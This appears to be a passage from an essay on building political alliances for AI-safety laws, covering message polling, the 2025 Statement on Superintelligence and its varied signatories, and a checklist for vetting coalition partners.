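An alliance changes what a campaign says, so message tests matter here, but campaign polls are a poor guide. For *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute showed 1,004 likely voters pairs of opposing statements, and more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI. But the institute wrote both sides of each pair, and it reported that voters rejected "fast-and-loose development", which hardly anybody would defend.

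In September 2026, the pollster David Shor tested support for government action on AI against the main counterargument, the risk from China. Zvi reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that large majorities in both parties still backed immediate action after reading about that risk. AI's importance to voters had also risen as much in a week as in the previous year, but it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. Safety messages may therefore survive the main counterargument but still not decide many votes.

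Neither result shows whether an anti-technology message works better than one like Martin's. The speech experiment by Battiston and colleagues came closest. It found hints that a balanced message puts off people who dislike technology, but it did not test a safety law. Zilinsky and Zeitzoff found that most people fall in the middle of their anti-technology scale, which suggests caution about writing a message for Joan, since people like her are a minority.

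A slogan that appeals to people who distrust technology can lower total support for a law. Suppose that one adult in ten is hostile to technology, and that a slogan about machines being forced on everyone raises support for a testing law by 8 points in that group but lowers it by 2 points among everyone else. Total support then falls by 1 point (a gain of 0.8 minus a loss of 1.8). The slogan raises total support only if it loses less than about 0.9 points among everyone else.

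Small losses like that are hard to detect. A researcher needs about 39,000 people per message to have an 80% chance of finding a one-point difference between two messages when about half of people support the law. For a three-point difference, the researcher needs about 4,400 per message.

Campaigners can't rely on instinct to tell which messages will persuade people. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns had tested more than 600 advertisements on over 500,000 people. Some advertisements were much more persuasive than others, but the features that predicted success changed from one election to the next. Similarly, knowing that a slogan worked against data centres in 2026 may not help campaigners choose one about superintelligence in 2028.

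### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is scientific consensus that it is safe.

Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* calls the signatories the most varied of any appeal about AI safety. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* describes the choice of Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck as an attempt to reach Trump's supporters.

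The short text made this possible. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* lists economic obsolescence, lost freedom, lost dignity, national security and extinction, so signatories could choose their own reason. The demand also did not require them to give anything up at the time, since it covered only systems that nobody had built. The musician will.i.am, for example, could sign it and keep making music with AI.

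In public, however, the coalition looked more like Martin than Joan. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a press release by Hardin (2026), quotes 11 signatories, and eight of them praise the benefits of AI or want more AI tools. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore wants people to "rapidly develop" tools that cure diseases. The institute chose the quotations, though, and many of the thousands of ordinary signatories may think otherwise.

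The signatories also disagreed about what they had signed. News reports called it a ban, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, so Bannon's listeners and Russell's students could each believe the version they preferred.

More than 50,000 people signed the petition to ban superintelligence within weeks, and by July 2026 the total was 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The United States has not adopted a ban. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month halt to AI training also failed to sway Silicon Valley, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). But Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari now wants Congress to pause advanced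 AI and ban superintelligence.

It is hard to credit the statement with that, because a summer of alarming incidents and resignations came in between, and Bannon had fought the moratorium on state AI laws months before he signed. The statement does show that a coalition can avoid drift if it has no members, meetings or leaders, only a fixed sentence. For the same reason, such a coalition can't negotiate with a senator who offers half of what it asks for.

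### Questions to ask before joining an alliance

1. Will both partners sign the same bill? Exchange the actual text. A partner who will endorse only "regulation" or "slowing down" may want a different law.
2. What will the partner do if the demand succeeds? Ask in advance what happens if a model passes its tests, or if the data centre moves to the next county.
3. Does the partner oppose anything you need? Read its platform and its past votes on research money, medical AI, foreign inspectors and visas.
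4. Would you have to repeat a claim you think is false? Draft the joint leaflet and have each side mark the sentences it doubts.
5. Who pays, and could you publish the list? Search incorporation, tax and election records as a hostile reporter would. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that Public First Action, a safety group that campaigns for transparency, had passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to political committees.
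6. What does the partner's name do to your support? Show randomly chosen people the same bill with and without the name, and compare the results by party.
7. How does either side leave? Write down an end date and the conduct that would end the alliance sooner, then look at how the partner treated the last member who called for violence.

Martin's invitation to the data-centre meeting does badly on the second question because most of the neighbours would be content if the developer built somewhere else. If they later asked him to support a liability bill, he and Joan could sign the same text and end their alliance on good terms when the bill passed.
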